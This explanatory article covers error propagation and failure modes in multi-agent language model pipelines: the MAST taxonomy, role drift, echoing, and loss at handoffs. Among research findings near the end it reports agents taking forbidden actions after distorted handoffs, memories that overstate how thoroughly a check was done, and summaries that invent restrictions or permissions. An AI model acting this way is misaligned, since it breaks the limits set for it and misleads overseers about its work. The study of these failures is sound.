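# Error Propagation and Emergent Failure in Multi-Agent Language Model Pipelines

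## What is a multi-agent pipeline, and when has it failed?

A multi-agent pipeline is a software system in which several AI agents work on one task and pass messages or files to one another. Each agent runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Developers use these pipelines to write software, research questions, answer customers and analyse companies. The pipelines fail often, and some of their failures cannot happen in a system with one agent, because the result depends on what the agents pass to one another as well as what each one does.

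An agent is more than the bare model. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, count three parts: the instructions it starts with, a record of the conversation so far, and some means of acting on its environment, usually by calling tools such as a web search or a program that runs code. ("LLM" is short for large language model.) Agents work in a loop, which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write out formally. At step $t$ the model takes in its history $h_t$ and chooses an action $\alpha_t = \pi(h_t)$, where $\pi$ is the decision rule that the model supplies. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, for instance a page of search results, and the system appends both to the history:

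$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

Then the loop starts again. Apart from what the model learned in training, this history is all the information an agent has. It has a maximum length, the context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When the history exceeds this limit, the system has to cut something.

In a hypothetical pipeline, four agents produce a report for a client on a fictional company, Ardley Pumps. A searcher finds the company's filings and copies out the important figures. An analyst turns the figures into a table with growth rates, and a writer turns the table into prose. A checker reviews the draft before the client gets it. An agent or program that checks other agents' work is called a verifier.

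A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. The searcher may have gone through forty pages of accounts, but the analyst receives half a page of notes, and the rest stays in the searcher's history. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, for cases where a specialist agent takes control of the conversation. It excludes cases where a manager agent calls the specialist as a tool and keeps control of the reply. The broader sense covers both, since in each case one agent works from what another has written.

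A trace is the full record of one run, with every agent's messages and actions in order. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents keeps one by default, and according to *Integrations and observability* it normally includes each model call, each tool call with its output, and each handoff. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a trace can end with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation.

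Some pipelines also have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results. The Ardley pipeline doesn't need one, because a few lines of ordinary code can pass the notes from the searcher to the analyst and so on. Kim and colleagues list several choices that an orchestrator's designer has to make: how the orchestrator combines results (by majority vote, say, or by writing a synthesis), whether it may overrule the other agents, whether memory carries over from one round of work to the next, and what counts as finished.

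### Why developers divide the work

One capable agent could probably write the whole Ardley report. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* advises starting with a single agent and adding others only when one of three conditions holds.

The most common problem is that the context window fills with material irrelevant to the current step, which can make answers worse. In Anthropic's example, a customer support agent looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history, which stays in the context window while the agent reasons about the fault. A separate lookup agent can read the same history and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens.

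Another reason to use several agents is that they can search different sources in parallel and get through more material than one agent could within its context window. Anthropic presents this as a gain in thoroughness more than in speed, because the total computation grows so much that the whole run often takes longer.

Developers also divide work in order to specialise. An agent with twenty or more tools has difficulty picking the right one, and some jobs call for instructions that clash, such as warmth towards a customer and severity towards a piece of code. Checking is a special case of this. A checker that runs as a separate agent starts with an empty history, so it does not inherit the assumptions or blind spots of the conversation that produced the work, as Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* points out. (Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and a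 subagent is an agent that works under another one.)

According to Anthropic, multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because agents duplicate context, send one another messages and summarise their results for each handoff. Every handoff also loses some information, an effect Anthropic compares to a game of telephone. The loss is worst when developers divide a job by type of work, with one agent writing code, another testing it and a third reviewing it, because each agent then lacks the reasons behind the others' choices. By that standard the Ardley pipeline is a doubtful design, though a very natural one.

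Some tasks are too large for one agent at any price. In September 2026 Anthropic described how a team of agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the proof-checking program Lean could verify, in just under two weeks with about six billion output tokens. Earlier attempts had failed. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, says agents lost track of the state of the work and repeated what others had done until a platform called Prove2Me gave them a shared tree of statements and their dependencies. Since then, developers have not settled on whether to use more agents or fewer. In October 2026 Anthropic published advice on folding subagents back into one main agent, which can improve quality and lower cost, and in November it described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of the same theorem.

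### Five arrangements

A pipeline's topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which others. The simplest is the chain, in which each agent works on the output of the one before. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* gives the example of a law firm that uses four agents to draw up a contract. The first picks a template, the second adapts the clauses, the third checks the text against regulations, and the fourth assesses the risks. The developers fix this order in advance, and no agent chooses which one runs next. Microsoft advises against using a chain when early stages may produce poor output and there is no reasonable way to stop later stages from building on it.

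Independent agents, by contrast, all work at the same time without seeing one another's output, and an aggregator merges what they produce. For example, four agents could each write a complete report on Ardley. How well this protects against errors depends on how the aggregator merges the outputs. An aggregator that takes a vote can reject a single wrong figure. In the version Kim and colleagues study, the aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them, so two contradictory revenue figures would both end up in the result. They chose this version so that any difference from a single agent would come from the parallel work alone.

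In a pipeline with a central orchestrator, each worker exchanges messages only with the orchestrator, which can compare all the results but must also relay any information that one worker has for another. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes an automated code review in which the agent checking security finds a flaw that matters to the agent assessing the design. The second agent learns of the flaw only if the orchestrator recognises the connection and passes the finding on, and important details often disappear after several such relays.

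In a peer-to-peer arrangement, every agent can send messages to every other, typically in rounds of debate that end in some consensus. With $n$ agents there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which makes 6 pairs for four agents and 45 for ten. Microsoft describes a more controlled arrangement, the group chat, in which a manager decides which agent responds next, and even there it suggests three agents or fewer. Agents can also read from and write to a common file or database instead of sending messages. They then don't have to relay information to each other, but two agents can keep responding to each other's findings, using tokens without making progress.

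A hybrid arrangement keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct links between workers. The writer of the Ardley report could then ask the analyst directly what a column heading means. Kim and colleagues compare all of these arrangements, except the chain, with one another and with a single agent. Real systems mix them freely. Anthropic says that in one common design, an orchestrator runs the overall job and the agents share a store of findings for one part of it.

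### One report, three runs

Cemri and colleagues say a multi-agent system fails when it does not achieve the intended objectives of its task. It makes sense to also count runs that break the task's constraints. If the Ardley pipeline's client allowed only free sources and the searcher bought a document, the run failed even if every figure in the report is right. Failure in this sense describes the whole run, whereas an error is made by a particular agent, and either can occur without the other.

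Suppose the pipeline is a chain that runs from searcher to analyst to writer to checker. Ardley's filing shows revenue of $482 million for the financial year ended 30 June 2025, up from $440 million the year before.

In the first run, the searcher swaps two digits and writes $428 million. The analyst correctly computes growth from that wrong number as $(428-440)/440$, or −2.7 per cent, and the writer drafts a paragraph about a company with shrinking sales. The checker has been told to compare every figure with the filing, so it finds the mismatch and sends the draft back. The analyst recalculates growth as +9.5 per cent, the writer replaces the paragraph, and the client receives a correct report, though later than planned. This is a contained error, meaning that the pipeline corrected an agent's mistake before it reached the result. The mistake passed through three handoffs before the checker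 caught it, so an error can be contained without being caught at once.

The second run is identical until the draft reaches the checker, which this time is told to compare it with the analyst's table. Both contain the figure of −2.7 per cent, so the checker finds no discrepancy and the client reads that Ardley is in decline. Error propagation occurs when one agent's error passes into the work of later agents. It happened in the first run too, but there the error did not reach the final result. The error also grew as it spread, from two swapped digits to a growth rate with the wrong sign, and then to a story about a company in trouble, which a client might act on. Later agents can instead make an error less serious. If the writer had left out the growth rate and said only that Ardley's sales run to hundreds of millions of dollars, the searcher's mistake would have done no harm.

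In the third run the searcher copies everything correctly, including the revenue of a rival, Brack Engineering, which sold $495 million in 2025 and whose financial year is the calendar year. The analyst has instructions to organise all figures by financial year, as the companies' own accounts do, so it puts 482 for Ardley and 495 for Brack in a column headed "2025". The writer has instructions to use calendar years throughout, because the client's other reports do. It reads the column as calendar 2025 and writes that Ardley sold less than Brack between January and December. The checker opens both filings, finds 482 and 495 under 2025, and approves the draft. But Ardley was growing, and it sold $506 million in calendar 2025, so the report has the two companies in the wrong order.

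Each agent followed its instructions without miscopying or miscalculating anything. The problem is that the analyst's and writer's instructions, though sensible on their own, do not fit together. In an emergent failure like this one, the whole system produces a bad result even though each agent acts acceptably given its instructions and what it knows. Anthropic warns of a similar problem in teams of agents that work in parallel, where two agents can produce conflicting work without either knowing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the wider concern that harmless quirks of individual agents might add up to outcomes that nobody wants.

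One could fairly object that a good analyst would have headed the column "year to June 2025" without being told to. If the analyst's instructions had required that label, leaving it out would have been an error, and the third run would be another case of propagation. Whether a failure counts as propagated or emergent therefore depends on the standard for an agent's conduct. The analyst followed its literal instructions but fell short of what a competent human analyst does unasked. The more an observer expects of each agent, the fewer failures will look emergent, and even a complete trace of the run cannot show how much to expect.

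## What goes wrong most often?

The most common recorded fault in multi-agent pipelines is that agents repeat steps they have already finished. This ranks first among the failure modes, or named, recurring ways in which a run goes wrong, in MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues built MAST from traces of real runs, and many later studies start from it. The next most common modes are reasoning towards one action and taking another, failing to notice when the job is finished, and disobeying some part of the task. Together, these four modes make up 53 per cent of the faults in the data. None resembles the swapped digits in the Ardley report, and a lone agent could commit all four, so it is unclear how much the ranking reveals about pipelines in particular.

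### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

Six experts, starting without a list of faults, read 150 traces from five open-source frameworks (software packages that supply a ready-made team of agents, or the parts for one) and described in their own words whatever went wrong. They compared these notes across systems, merged the ones that described the same thing, and stopped when new traces revealed no new faults. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. Each expert spent over 20 hours on the work, or about 50 minutes per trace if they divided the traces evenly.

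Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the definitions in the same way. They labelled five traces independently, met to settle their disagreements, and rewrote or merged definitions where they had to. They did this three times, with 15 traces in all. In the final rounds their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

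Here $p_o$ is the proportion of decisions on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Chance agreement can be high when a fault is rare. Two annotators who each mark a fault at random in one trace in ten will agree 82 per cent of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), mostly because neither marks it.

Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some labelled examples, then had it label the full dataset of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks. People also annotated 210 of these runs, 30 per framework. The other 1,432 have only the model's labels.

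Three of the seven frameworks, AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev, supply 83 per cent of the runs. AG2, a toolkit whose agents mostly solved maths problems and exam questions, supplies 597. MetaGPT supplies 430 and ChatDev 330, and both simulate a software company whose agents play roles such as programmer and tester. Magentic-One, a general-purpose assistant, supplies 195. HyperAgent (which fixes bugs), AppWorld (which operates everyday apps such as email) and OpenManus supply 30 each.

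### The fourteen modes

| Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | | **44.2%** |
| Step repetition | An agent redoes work that the run has already completed | 15.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise that they should stop, and carry on | 12.4% |
| Disobeying the task specification | The work breaks a requirement or limit set in the task | 11.8% |
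| Loss of conversation history | Recent events drop out of the record and an agent returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role, for example by doing another's job | 1.5% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **32.35%** |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent does something other than what its own reasoning concluded | 13.2% |
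| Task derailment | The work drifts to a different question | 7.4% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when information is missing or unclear | 6.8% |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue starts again for no good reason and may lose its progress | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards a useful contribution | 1.9% |
| Information withholding | An agent has something that others need and doesn't pass it on | 0.85% |
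| **Task verification** | | **23.5%** |
| Incorrect verification | Agents check the work badly and miss what matters | 9.1% |
| No or incomplete verification | Agents skip the check or do only part of it | 8.2% |
| Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met the goal or exchanged what they need | 6.2% |

In one AG2 run, an assistant correctly worked out that a problem about ribbon and gift bows had no answer because the amount of ribbon was missing. The other agent kept telling it to continue, and the assistant kept replying that it needed more information. Annotators labelled this a failure to recognise when to stop. In another AG2 run, the agents were asked how many people Courtney had said attended a concert. She had said 48, but they calculated how much she had overstated the attendance and answered 8, which counts as derailment. In AppWorld, an agent operating Spotify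 asked its supervisor for an access token, and the supervisor used the account password instead of asking what a token was.

Annotators do not always give similar behaviour the same label. In HyperAgent, a Navigator agent searches the code and reports to a Planner. In three of the published examples, the Navigator works out a possible fix but leaves it out of its report. Annotators labelled one of these as information withholding and disobedience to the role, and another as a mismatch between reasoning and action. They labelled the third as step repetition, a conversation reset and disobedience to the role, though other faults in that run may explain those labels. Reasoning-action mismatch accounts for 13.2 per cent of all labels and information withholding for 0.85 per cent, but the two can describe nearly the same event, so the low figure for withholding is weak evidence that it is rare.

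### What the percentages count

The fourteen shares add up to 100 per cent, allowing for rounding, so they are shares of all labels. One run can carry several labels, so a mode's share of labels is very different from the share of runs in which it appears. Cemri and colleagues give separate counts for 400 runs on two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with 100 runs for each pairing of model and framework. For some of the modes, the table shows the number of runs out of 100 in which each appeared.

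| Failure mode | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder | MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | 20 | 16 | 93 | 18 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| No or incomplete verification | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |
| Incorrect verification | 12 | 32 | 69 | 56 |
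| Labels per run, all 14 modes | 2.9 | 2.1 | 8.0 | 5.8 |

Agents repeated steps in 327 of these 400 runs, or 82 per cent. Yet step repetition accounts for only 17 per cent of the 1,887 labels, close to its 15.7 per cent share in the whole dataset.

Counting labels also gives more weight to runs that go wrong in many ways. The 200 CodeLlama runs are 12 per cent of the dataset but average 6.9 labels each, while AG2's runs average between 2.2 and 3.1, depending on the benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). If the remaining runs resemble AG2's and the researchers pooled all the labels, roughly a quarter of MAST's labels come from CodeLlama, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 that few developers would now put in a pipeline.

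The mix of faults depends considerably on a framework's design. With the same Qwen model, ChatDev's agents repeated themselves and failed to stop far more often than MetaGPT's, while MetaGPT's agents stopped too early and checked too little. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT likewise had 60 to 68 per cent fewer faults than ChatDev in the design and inter-agent categories but 1.56 times as many in verification. Cemri and colleagues attribute MetaGPT's advantage to its written procedures, which hold agents to their specifications, and ChatDev's to its separate phases for review and testing. Changes to ChatDev's prompts and arrangement improved its results modestly. With CodeLlama much of the contrast disappears, presumably because a weak enough model shows most kinds of fault in any framework.

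The profiles of the smaller frameworks are more tentative, since each is based on only 30 runs and each framework was tested on a different kind of task. AppWorld's agents often stop too early, perhaps because no fixed workflow determines when a task is finished. OpenManus and HyperAgent tend to repeat steps, and HyperAgent also tends to verify its work incorrectly.

### How often do the systems fail?

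The share of labels in each failure category does not show how often systems fail. Cemri and colleagues measured failure rates separately and found that they ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent. The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and early 2025. They were not all tested on the same benchmark, so the range reflects differences between tasks as well as between systems.

Current models do better, but most of the newer measurements are of single agents on other tasks. On the general tasks in *Claw-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3 per cent in at least one of three attempts and 75.2 per cent in all three. Opus 4.6 solved 80.8 and 70.8 per cent, so the newer model improved more at solving a task at least once than at solving it every time. On *ITBench-AA*, a test by IBM and the firm Artificial Analysis of whether agents can diagnose faults in live computer systems,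 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47 per cent.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents debated answers to 7,300 tasks and got 3,543 of them (49 per cent) wrong. The agents ran on open-weight models, some of them very small. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. That drop is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst systems in MAST, so a failure rate means little unless the task and tools are also reported.

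### How far to trust the labels

The agreement of 0.88 was measured on 15 traces, after the annotators had spent the earlier rounds arguing over the definitions, so it shows how consistent people can become after training one another. A further round on two frameworks outside the original five gave 0.79, which is still good.

Other groups tend to report lower agreement between annotators. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to four categories and had three annotators practise on reference examples first. Their agreement on each run's main category was 0.62, using a version of kappa for more than two people. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the errors in 60 failed runs into 17 types. Kappa was 0.54 between the model and the people, and about the same between the two people. These studies gave annotators different tasks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable,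 but 0.88 looks like the high end.

The automatic labeller adds errors of its own. On traces that people had already labelled, it was 94 per cent accurate, but it missed 23 per cent of the faults that people had marked (recall 0.77), and about 17 per cent of the faults it reported had no human label (precision 0.83). The accuracy figure overstates how well it performs. The three numbers imply that people had ticked only about 16 per cent of the boxes, or roughly two modes per run, so a labeller that never ticked anything would have been 84 per cent accurate. The choice of model also matters. In *MAESTRO* (2026), different models that judged the same outputs disagreed about the detailed causes of failure.

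The categories have also changed between versions. An earlier workshop paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 modes in four categories, one of which was "organizational breakdowns". *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes shares from another version, based on about 200 traces, with 41.77 per cent for specification issues, 36.94 for inter-agent misalignment and 21.30 for verification. The published figures are similar, at 44.2, 32.35 and 23.5. The rough proportions seem fairly stable, but the number of modes and the boundaries between them depend on choices that the researchers could reasonably have made differently.

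### Would a lone agent make the same mistakes?

For MAST, Cemri and colleagues did not label the faults of a single agent doing the same tasks, so we cannot tell from their data which faults come from dividing the work and which come from the language models themselves.

Some of the same researchers later applied MAST to agents working alone. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) labelled 310 runs in which a single agent diagnosed outages. Reasoning–action mismatch, the largest mode under "inter-agent misalignment", occurred even though no other agent was involved. It appeared in 92 per cent of the failed runs on Kimi K2, 94 per cent of runs on GPT-OSS-120B and 31 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash.

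Under MAST's definitions, only withholding information and ignoring another agent's input strictly require a second agent, and together they account for 2.75 per cent of its labels. The other 97 per cent can still involve interaction between agents. The ribbon conversation, for example, went on because a second agent kept telling the assistant to continue, but MAST files that under system design. The category names are therefore a poor guide to whether a fault arose inside one agent or between two.

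*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compares a single agent with a multi-agent system on the same customer service tasks. It focuses on wrongful writes, where an agent changes a database when the correct handling required no change. There was no detectable difference in wrongful writes between the two systems. More of the multi-agent runs ended in exhaustion or inaction, while other kinds of failure were less common.

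### Common faults and harmful faults

A common error may do little harm. Pitre and colleagues also had a language model label errors in 500 successful debates without telling it the outcomes, and it found at least one in 91.2 per cent of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 per cent of successful debates and 35 per cent of failed ones.

Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT and concluded that agents fail to recognize when to stop, or withhold information, almost only in failed runs. The evidence is thin, because the percentages they report are consistent with 30 runs per framework, which would mean that four runs had the termination fault and two had withheld information.

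The later data on single agents are more informative. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents on Gemini 3 Flash verified incorrectly in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent. Step repetition, the most common failure mode in MAST, was more frequent in Gemini's successful runs (71 per cent) than in its failed ones (59 per cent). Sebin and colleagues sensibly suggest that an agent may query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. However, their division of failure modes into fatal and recoverable is shaky, because they list incorrect verification as both.

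### What MAST leaves out

Annotators who use MAST label symptoms. In the Ardley run where the checker compared the draft with the analyst's table, they would probably mark the verification as incomplete. They would have no obvious label for the searcher's swapped digits, and no way to show that those digits led to a wrong growth rate and then a story about decline. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which uses MAST to sort failed runs, accordingly treats the labels as descriptions of the failures, not their causes.

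MAST also has no failure mode for hallucination, where a model presents a false statement as fact, so it has none for a hallucination that spreads from agent to agent. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that models hallucinate, but they deliberately focused on faults that better design could reduce even if the models stayed the same.

MAST has no direct name for the root cause of about half the failures in one group of runs from *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). *AgentRx* gives each failed run one of nine root-cause labels, which describes the critical failure, the earliest one from which the run does not recover. The group contains 45 of the paper's 170 runs, 35 from MAST and 10 from another collection. The critical failure was a misread tool output in 33.3 per cent of the group and invented information in 17.8 per cent, though the second category also includes leaving out relevant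 information without justification. Another third failed because an agent did not follow its instructions or plan, which MAST does cover.

Barke and colleagues' use of a single label has other drawbacks. Their list of failure types has no entry for a check that misses an error, a repeated step or a message that one agent fails to pass on. They found 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, but they count only one per run in the distribution of root causes. When a verifier accepts a wrong figure, that will rarely be the first failure in the run, so this method hides the faults that MAST groups under verification.

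Pitre and colleagues built a taxonomy of six broad categories from 3,211 failed debates. Failures of recovery or correction appeared in 94.9 per cent of them, and faults in how the group reached agreement in 83.4 per cent. Failed and successful debates differed most in persistent wrong framing, where the group keeps working from a mistaken view of the question. It appeared in 60 per cent of failed debates and 8 per cent of successful ones. Some of this is nearly circular, because a debate that corrects its errors usually doesn't fail. Still, the result fits MAST's verification category and suggests that what happens after a mistake matters more than whether an agent makes one. The taxonomy leaves out software development and other work in which agents interact mainly through files and tools.

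*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that act for different people or organisations and cannot see one another's files. It identifies 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, an agent states that a document was "not provided" when another agent, which it never contacted, has it. This is close to MAST's failure to ask for clarification. Other modes, such as two parties filing records that contradict each other, have no clear counterpart in MAST. The researchers deliberately left out general weaknesses of the models, so their list is narrower than MAST but much more clearly about what happens between agents.

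Security teams also catalogue failures. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) covers safety and security failures, and its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revises that taxonomy after a year of red teaming, in which staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. This work is more useful for learning what an attacker could cause than for learning what goes wrong in ordinary use.

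There may be no single right list of faults. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes the TRAIL taxonomy, which sorts faults into reasoning, system execution, and planning and coordination, and others that sort them by the part of the agent or the stage of the task. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) had language models write a new taxonomy for each of six domains from that domain's own traces. They measured the overlap between two taxonomies as the number of entries in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.14, equivalent to two lists of 20 entries sharing five. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers grouped the entries into broad families.

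In practice, MAST's fixed list of fourteen failure modes works better than you would expect from those numbers. In one test, a programming agent running on GPT-5 solved 25 of 50 tasks when it wasn't prompted to review its work. It solved 34 when it checked its work against MAST's list, and 35 when it used a catalogue written for that system.

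## Why do agents leave their roles and misinform one another?

Agents leave their roles because a role is only a few sentences among the thousands of tokens that a model reads before it acts. They misinform one another because each agent knows only what is in its own history, where the information is often another agent's summary. In the Ardley pipeline, the checker and the writer could run on the same model, with only a paragraph at the top of the checker's history to give it a different role. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) contrasts this with older multi-agent software, whose designers wrote the rules outside the agents so that the system could block or punish a breach, which a role prompt alone cannot do.

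### How a role fades

Role drift is an agent's gradual departure from the role its instructions gave it. As the conversation grows, those instructions become a smaller share of what the model reads. If a checking agent's role description takes up 200 tokens and it receives forty messages of 500 tokens each, the description makes up only about 1 per cent of the text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one hypothesis, that the conversation gradually outweighs the original instruction. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, add that this conversation consists largely of other agents planning, searching and approving things, so it is full of examples of other roles. Once the checking agent writes a planning message, that message joins its history and presumably makes another more likely.

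Where the role text appears matters, as well as its share of the context. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent whose persona, Paul, dropped out of its initial instructions but remained in the conversation. The agent then treated Paul as someone else.

The most detailed measurements come from *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), in which a customer's agent bargained with a seller's agent over hotel rooms, cars or supplies. Each agent had private goals and tools, and saw only the other's messages. In more than 2,500 conversations between 22 versions of the customer and three sellers, the researchers looked for echoing, in which an agent abandons its identity and mirrors its partner. In one hotel booking, the customer's agent began to talk like hotel staff and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

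Depending on the model and setting, agents echoed in 5 to 70 per cent of conversations, starting at turn 7.6 on average. The researchers searched for echoing only in the runs that ended in a deal, about 93 per cent of the total, so every echoing conversation they found would count as a success by the usual measure. GPT-4o judged the conversations and agreed with people on 91.1 per cent of the 150 that people checked.

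Dilution of the instructions explains some of this but not all. Echoing became more likely as conversations went on, but GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which seldom echoed, did so early, around turns three and four. Customer agents echoed more than seller agents, possibly because companies train models mostly to act for a business. The setting also mattered, as GPT-4o echoed in 58 per cent of car sales but 17 per cent of supply negotiations.

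Letting models reason before they answered lowered the average echoing rate only from 37.7 to 32.8 per cent. Telling the customer's agent that the hotel's revenue was not its concern helped modestly. Making the agent state its role in every message worked best, cutting echoing to about 9 per cent in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. This fits the dilution account, since each message puts the role back into the newest part of the history. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are probably out of date.

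Maliha and colleagues studied larger teams with ten or twelve roles, such as planner, retriever and verifier. Given only role prompts, ten agents running on the same model stayed in role in 72.6 per cent of turns on a set of office tasks. Twelve agents running on at least five model families did so in 67.4 per cent. Adding a controller that checked each message against the sender's role, and had it rewritten where necessary, raised these figures to 91.8 and 93.5 per cent. Task success in the ten-agent team rose from 61.3 to 74.6 per cent.

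Those scores average over all turns, so they don't show whether agents drift further over time. A single agent doing the whole job also scored only 68.1 per cent for staying in role, although it is hard to see what leaving its role would mean. Some of the apparent drift may therefore come from the scoring.

*Drift No More* (2026) describes a conversation in which, by turn 47, the agent responsible for writing to memory had started answering users directly and the planner was still using a budget that had changed 12 turns earlier. The study's AI judges disagreed about role drift mostly when an agent did something helpful outside its authority. Such help can be harmless, as when Ardley's analyst corrects the writer's spelling. But if the checker recalculates the growth rate itself, no independent agent is left to check it.

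Two other studies reached different results on whether models drift during ordinary technical work. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity and found that they drifted most in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed stable in coding conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that some models did drift during coding sessions, one of which was 9,643 steps long, and that summarising the context didn't reliably reset them. Both results could be true, because the drift in *ContextEcho* was mostly in the models' identity and tone, and its sessions were far longer than those in *The Assistant Axis*.

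The term "agent drift" comes from Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026), which reports that drift cuts task success from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent. These figures come from a simulation, not from measurements of working agents.

### What a handoff loses

An agent that keeps to its role can still pass on a poor account of its work. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this loss with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. Players who are given the rules in 300 characters almost always win, so a note of that length can hold what they need to know. Liu compared a single agent that played a game eight times and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played once each. Each agent in the chain left the next a note of at most 300 characters, based on the previous note and its own attempt. All six models did worse in the chain.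 After eight agents, a chain performed at the level a lone agent reached after two and a half to four attempts.

Liu then varied what the agents received and what the note writers could read. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average score out of five over attempts five to eight, on the ten games where its chain lost most.

| What each new attempt starts from | Score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
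| A note of the same length, written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record, with no note | 4.29 |
| The same agent's own complete history | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent caused no loss. Condensing the record into one note lost 0.82 points, and summarising earlier summaries lost another 1.82, or 70 per cent of the total loss. These figures come from the ten worst games, which inflates that share somewhat. Across all 56 games, notes written from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or 61 per cent.

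Liu attributes the losses to rules that become apparent only over several attempts. Early in a chain, no agent yet understands the scattered clues, so the writer leaves them out and the next agent cannot combine them with its own observations. The notes are consistent with this account. A correct fact survived into the next note 89 per cent of the time, but a missing fact appeared there only 14 per cent of the time. Asking writers to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and ruled out didn't help, but longer notes did, apparently because they had room for raw observations. Liu recommends storing the full record and writing every new summary from it, and does not claim that losses in real work would be as large as in these games.

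A summary can also keep a fact but drop its consequences. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer finds that nobody has given security approval for sending out a document. The handoff describes the approval as a formality to complete later, and the next agent notes the gap but asks to send the document anyway. The researchers distorted such handoffs in several ways across 1,296 episodes, in all of which the reviewer had spotted the problem. When the handoff left the approval to a later agent, the executing agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8 per cent of episodes, compared with none when it received the restriction intact.

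These rates reflect the distortions the researchers chose and instructions that allowed the executing agent to proceed despite a caveat, so they don't show how often ordinary handoffs go wrong. The effects of the repairs are more informative. With no repair, agents chose a forbidden action in 81.2 per cent of one set of episodes. Adding the missing condition to the handoff, such as the need for approval, lowered this only to 73.4 per cent, whereas adding an explicit label telling the agent to stop lowered it to zero. A useful summary therefore has to state what a finding forbids.

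In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich reports seeing caveats disappear as agents in the AI Village repeatedly condensed their own memories. The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents share goals and a group chat. After enough rounds of condensing, the claim "I checked the document thoroughly" can remain in memory even if the check was partial.

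Agents sometimes include rules in their summaries that nobody gave them. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found an invented restriction in 1.2 to 2.4 per cent of agents' handoff summaries and an invented permission in 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. AI models checked only the summaries that an automatic filter had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. At a rate of 1 per cent, a run with 100 independent summaries would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one invented rule ($1 - 0.99^{100}$).

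### What the sender omits and the receiver guesses

A sender usually cannot see what the receiver lacks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build AI agents, found that in 29 of 292 builds (9.9 per cent) the orchestrator had a necessary detail but never included it in a message to the agents that needed it. The true figure is higher, because the count excludes details that the orchestrator passed on too late.

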